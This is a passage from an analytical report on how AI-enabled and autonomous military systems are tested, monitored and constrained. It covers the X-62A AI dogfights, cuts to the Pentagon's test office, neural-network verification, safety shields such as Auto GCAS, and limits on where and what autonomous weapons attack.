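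Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the two pilots aboard never had to take control from the AI during the build-up to the dogfights. If that was true of all 21 flights, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a pilot would have to take over is about 13% per flight. The pilots switched between several agents, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the flights, so probably no single version flew all 21, and the bound for any one version would then be higher.

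Changing the agent often made sense in an experiment, because engineers could correct a problem before the next flight. They could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. In related tests, they switched algorithms aboard the X-62A in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. But each correction also makes the earlier flights weaker evidence about the version that flies next. A programme that aims to certify a weapon would at some point have to stop changing the agent and collect test results on the final version.

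Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights, citing classification. According to Breaking Defense, he also argued that the question misses much of what the team tested, and DARPA said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. His argument is reasonable for an experiment about safety, but outsiders still cannot tell from these statements how well the agents fought or how close they came to breaking a rule.

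The dogfight tests continued in 2024, according to DARPA. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that by 2025 the X-62A still did not use real combat sensors, and that its tests did not cover contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force began to address the lack of combat sensors in April 2026, when AI agents used live data from an infrared pod to steer the aircraft towards airborne targets. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

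The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not include the number of failed attempts. If no attempts failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10.5%. Counting each flight as one trial would raise that bound to about 31%. This may be fairer, because intercepts on the same flight share the same weather and equipment.

In July 2026, an AI agent flew a converted fleet F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base, so the Air Force no longer depends on a single test jet. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents together in beyond-visual-range combat. James Valpiani, then the programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

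### Testing a method that has no right answers

Testers of a clustering program do not have the correct groupings for the data it will process in use, but they can make test data with known groupings. A navy could record pulses from its own radars, mix the recordings and check whether a receiver separates the pulses by radar. A common measure is the share of all pulse pairs that the program correctly grouped together or kept apart.

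Suppose pulses 1, 2 and 3 came from one radar and pulses 4, 5 and 6 from another, and the program returns the groups 1234 and 56. It has correctly grouped or separated 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%. A program that put every pulse in its own group would be useless, yet it would get 9 pairs right, or 60%. Testers therefore often use a version of the score that corrects for chance.

Analysts can also remove the structure from the data and check whether the program still finds groups. With vehicle tracks, they would shuffle the distances among the vehicles, then shuffle the numbers of stops separately. This keeps the same values for each measurement but removes any link between distance and stops. If the groups in the shuffled data are as tight as those in the real data, the analysts have no reason to think that the groups reflect a real combination of habits.

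Some changes to aerial pictures should not affect how a program groups the vehicles in them. Testers could alter the time stamps, or photograph the same vehicles with another camera, and count how many vehicles change groups. This can expose a program that groups vehicles by which drone photographed them.

A navy can test a program that flags unusual ships by staging unusual behaviour. For example, a friendly ship might loiter over an undersea cable on 60 separate days. If the program flags it every time, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%, but only for ships that loiter in the same way. A saboteur might instead drop an anchor while passing at normal speed. False alarms are easier to measure, because analysts can investigate a random sample of the ships the program flags in ordinary traffic.

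### Who checks the tests?

In the United States, the armed services test their own weapons, and a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks that the tests are realistic and adequate. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had performed badly, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In December 2024, the Department of Defense (2024) issued a manual on how to conduct operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

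Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times (2025). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) describes some of the office's functions as redundant and not required by law, and argues that they slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

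Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts for air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Posts for cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and, if the total has not changed since 2025, nearly four in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

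These staff members know the work best, but they also have an interest in a larger office, and the GAO summary identifies no faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. Former officials suggested that the office's second opinions might get worse without any effect on safety, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). That may be right for conventional weapons, but a learned system gives an independent reviewer more to do, because each retrained version may need new tests and somebody has to judge whether the test conditions were varied enough. The realistic tests that Directive 3000.09 requires are also less useful if nobody has time to question them.

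The Department's written guidance on AI is still incomplete. Its February 2025 guidebook leaves a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later editions. Its September guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it would not cover a clustering program in an intelligence office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) called on the Department to update its test policies more generally. The Department had not acted on any of the report's 13 recommendations by August 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

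Congress has pushed for more testing. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department to request enough money for the test office to carry out its legal duties. It also orders a framework, including test procedures, for assessing major AI systems, according to Lawfare. But Hegseth has listed test and evaluation among the barriers to adopting AI and set up a team that can waive requirements not set by law, according to Air University.

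Outsiders now have less information for judging this dispute. By the end of July 2026, the test office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

### Monitoring a system in use

Testing can continue after a system enters service. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, recommend that the Defense Department treat testing as a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life, not as a single event. The most direct way to keep testing a learned system in service is to compare its error rate in use with the rate that testers measured.

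Suppose tests of a vehicle recogniser found an error rate of 1%, so its users expect about two errors in 200 missions. If they confirm six, they should probably stop using it, because the chance of six or more would be less than 2% if the error rate were still 1%. Four errors would be much weaker evidence, since the chance of four or more would be about 14%.

In war, users may never learn whether a recogniser's answer was right, for example if nobody can reach a burnt-out vehicle to identify it. They can still monitor the inputs. If the test pictures had an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 unrelated pictures should usually fall within about 4 points of 120. An average of 131 would be a clear sign that conditions had changed, even though a single picture with that brightness would be unremarkable. The recogniser might still work well on brighter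 pictures, so the change would justify new tests but would not prove a fault. Monitoring will also miss any change that nobody thought to measure.

Monitoring depends on getting data back. A reusable drone can return with its records, but a munition that explodes on its target has to transmit them first, and the enemy may be jamming its radio. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for communicating with an operator. The owners of such a weapon have to rely almost entirely on the tests they ran before launch.

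## Can proofs and fixed limits make up for a policy nobody can explain?

Proofs and fixed limits can partly make up for a policy nobody can explain, because they let engineers guarantee some things about its behaviour, such as that an aircraft will not fly below a certain height. Engineers can prove facts about the network, add a simple mechanism that overrides it, or limit where, when and against what it operates. Unlike a test result, such a guarantee can cover situations that nobody tried. But it covers only what people can write down as a rule and the system can measure, and nobody has written such a rule for telling a soldier from a civilian.

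### Proving what a network will never do

A verifier is a program that checks whether a claim about a network's outputs holds for every input in a given range. It may prove the claim, find an input that violates it (a counterexample), or run out of time.

Suppose a drone has a tiny network that slows it down when its target drifts away from the centre of the camera picture. The input x is the target's offset, from −10 degrees on the left to 10 degrees on the right. The network's two neurons calculate

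a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

and the output, a + b, is the reduction in speed in metres per second. The drone would stall if it slowed by more than 15, so its builders want proof that this cannot happen.

The verifier first works out each neuron's range separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 10, so their sum cannot exceed 20. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for a target on the far left and the far right at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the output is at most 10. If x is negative, a is 0 and the output is again at most 10. The claim therefore holds for every possible offset, which testing a thousand offsets could not have established.

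Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons might have 2³⁰⁰ cases, far more than any computer could check. Verifiers avoid most of this splitting into cases because the range of a neuron's possible inputs is often entirely positive or entirely negative.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes and were a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network uses another aircraft's position, heading and speed to advise either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn left or right. The researchers proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. One proof for a single network took 50 hours, and some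 attempts ran out of time. The verifier also found an input for which a network contradicted the lookup table, a fault that engineers could correct by retraining.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year's contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven entered the next one. The winning program in 2026 settled all 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks with a limit of about two minutes each, and many took about two seconds. The 2026 paper also covers much larger networks.

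| Network | Weights and constants | What one check covers | Winning program's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | Changes to the pixels of one picture | 18 of 18 claims proved |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes to the pixels of one picture | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range of encounters between two aircraft | All 186 proved or disproved |
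| Controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | Stability across part of the range of flight conditions | 68 of 80 proved, 12 disproved |

The proofs for the largest network cover less than its size suggests, because each concerns one picture and slightly altered versions of it. The quadcopter checks are closer to what a commander would want, since they cover the controller together with a model of how the aircraft moves. But the quadcopter network is tiny, and the competition included no air-combat policy.

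Builders can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a small image classifier that classified 84% of test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the classifier would still be right if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. A version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps was right on 57% of pictures, with proofs for 35%.

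Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, one program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another gave 58. The winner gave only one. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### How a shield keeps an aircraft off the ground

Engineers can avoid having to prove anything about a network by putting a shield between it and the controls. The shield relies on the set of recoverable states, from which a known manoeuvre can still keep the system within its limits. If the policy's chosen action would take the system out of this set, the shield replaces that action with a safe one.

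Suppose an aircraft must stay above 150 metres. It is descending at 50 metres per second, and a steady pull-up would stop the descent in four seconds. Its average rate of descent during the pull-up would be 25 metres per second, so it would lose 25 × 4 = 100 metres. The shield must therefore start the pull-up by 250 metres. At 240 metres the aircraft is still above the limit, but it can no longer stop descending in time.

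The same pull-up takes longer from a faster descent. If v is the rate of descent, the aircraft loses v²/25 metres, and its state is recoverable if

height − v²/25 ≥ 150

If the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, the shield has to act by a height of 550 metres, and at 20 metres per second, by 166 metres. A shield that checks only twice a second needs another 25 metres in the original example, because the aircraft could fall that far between checks. If the altimeter can also be wrong by 20 metres, the shield has to act at 295 metres instead of 250. But the calculation uses only the height and rate of descent, so engineers don't need to know why the policy put the aircraft into a dive.

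In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how to compute shields for RL by treating the problem as a game against the environment. The recoverable states are those from which the shield can win whatever the environment does. In one of their examples, an RL program controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Opening the valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and it must then stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield blocks the program from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Within that limit, the program can learn whichever filling pattern uses the least energy.

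The guarantee depends on the numbers being right. If the real inflow were 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the tank to 102. The shield also has to stay on after training, because a policy that the shield always corrected may still choose unsafe actions. More recent software makes shields easier to build, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates it only in small grid worlds, where an agent must avoid lava or a pursuer.

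Fighter aircraft already carry a shield of this kind, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). It works even if the pilot is unconscious. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes an F-16 trainee who passed out under high g-forces and survived.

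Test crews performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before Auto GCAS entered service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

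This is unusually good evidence for a shield because it comes from real aircraft in danger. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. A list of saves cannot confirm that figure, since it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Auto GCAS relies on satellite navigation and a stored map of the terrain, so it might not protect an aircraft from a new mast that isn't on the map.

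Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler shield in September 2024 on the X-62A, the aircraft that flew DARPA's AI dogfights. Instead of taking over all at once, it mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. During five flights, a pilot tried to cross a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and the boundary of a permitted area, and the shield kept the aircraft within all three. The aircraft did exceed its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because its response was more complicated than the shield's model of it. The shield also began to intervene well above the floor, which would be a disadvantage in combat.

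A human pilot flew these tests, but the same mathematics applies if software issues the commands. *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercept* (Bailey, 2026) reports that a later X-62A programme tested an autonomous agent and "enhanced autonomy safety rules".

### Limits on where, when and what a weapon attacks

Limits on where a weapon can operate, for how long and against what types of target, like those in the UN drafts, make its effects more predictable, as Kayser and Pletsch (2023) argue in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

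Fixed limits can rule out most of the possible outcomes. An armed drone that flies at 40 metres per second for 30 minutes can travel 72 kilometres. If people can't predict what its policy will do, it might strike anywhere in a circle of about 16,000 square kilometres. Cutting the flight to ten minutes reduces this area to about 1,800 square kilometres, and confining the drone to a square five kilometres on a side reduces it to 25 square kilometres.

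| Limit | What it rules out | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside the boundary | Navigation, and a shield that turns the drone back in time |
| Time | Attacks after conditions may have changed | A clock |
| Number of engagements | More than the permitted number of attacks | A counter |
| Type of target | Attacks on other kinds of object | The recogniser |
| No learning in the field | Changes to the policy after testing | A lock on the network's weights |
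| Self-deactivation | Attacks after a fault or a missed signal | A fault detector and a reliable off switch |

The limits are more useful together. Suppose the drone has two missiles, and surveillance shows that no single missile could kill more than three civilians anywhere in the area. Then, as long as something separate from the network counts the missiles and enforces the boundary, the drone cannot kill more than six civilians, even if the policy chooses the worst possible targets. The time limit matters because the figure of three becomes unreliable as people move. The commander still has to judge whether the attack is worth that risk, but can do so without predicting which targets the drone will choose.

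Jamming the radio link prevents an operator from calling off an attack, though it does not affect a clock or a counter aboard the drone. If the drone attacks unless someone stops it, jamming therefore removes the human check. Requiring permission to attack avoids this problem, but it lets an enemy protect its tanks with a radio jammer. A drone that deactivates itself after losing the signal has the same weakness.

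An enemy may jam satellite navigation too. The drone then has to estimate its position from its own movements, with an error that might grow by 100 metres a minute. To be sure of staying inside its square after ten minutes, it would have to keep a kilometre away from every edge, which reduces the area it can use from 25 square kilometres to 9. After 25 minutes it would have no usable area left and would have to stop attacking. Its builders could let it continue with a larger possible error, but then they could no longer guarantee that it would stay inside the boundary.

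### Why "do not strike a civilian" is different

A shield can use an altimeter to check the rule "Do not descend below 150 metres", but no instrument measures whether someone is a civilian. Kayser and Pletsch point out that a person's legal status can change with their conduct and the context. For example, a soldier becomes protected the moment they surrender, and they may do so by moving only their hands.

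Builders can replace the rule with one that a computer can check, such as "fire only at objects that the recogniser scores above 0.95 as tanks". A shield could enforce this rule perfectly, but if the recogniser gave a bus a score of 0.99, the shield would allow the launch. The shield would guarantee only that the score was above 0.95, so the safety of the people on the bus would still depend on the recogniser's error rate.

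A verifier can only check a range of inputs given in numbers, and nobody can write down the range that contains every picture of a bus. One workaround is to have a second network generate pictures from a few numbers, and then to prove something about every picture it can make. The proof doesn't cover any other pictures. The 2026 competition included such a test, with generated pictures of a vehicle on a road. The two best programs each proved 8 of its 21 claims and disproved 12.

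Even rules about physical quantities can be wrong or incomplete. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be a network's worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Thirty-five of their networks broke this rule, and the researchers later decided the behaviour was acceptable. In some X-62A tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while the shield was protecting its height and position, because the shield had no rule about speed.

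Commanders can limit a weapon to missions in which the missing rule matters less, such as attacking only warships, or only military radars, in areas with no civilians. A recogniser that mistakes a rock for a radar would then waste a missile but probably not kill a civilian. Kayser and Pletsch note that guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which fire automatically at incoming missiles, have raised far fewer concerns than newer systems. These guns stay close to their users and have simple targets. Some risk remains even with simple targets. Patriot batteries, for example, have mistaken friendly jets for missiles.

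This approach makes a weapon less useful militarily. Suppose an enemy has 20 warships at sea, 30 radars in uninhabited areas and 150 armoured vehicles in or near towns. A weapon restricted to the ships and radars can attack only a quarter of these targets. The enemy can reduce that share further by moving its radars into towns. It can also switch them off, although this would help the attacker too, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles.

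The restriction prevents fewer attacks if people can still approve attacks on the other 150 targets one by one. To do that, they need a working link, which jamming can cut, and enough time to check each target. The restriction therefore prevents the most attacks along a heavily jammed front line near towns, where armed forces also have the strongest reason to want autonomous weapons. There they can keep the limits and give up some attacks, or relax the limits and trust the recogniser to protect civilians on the basis of its test results.
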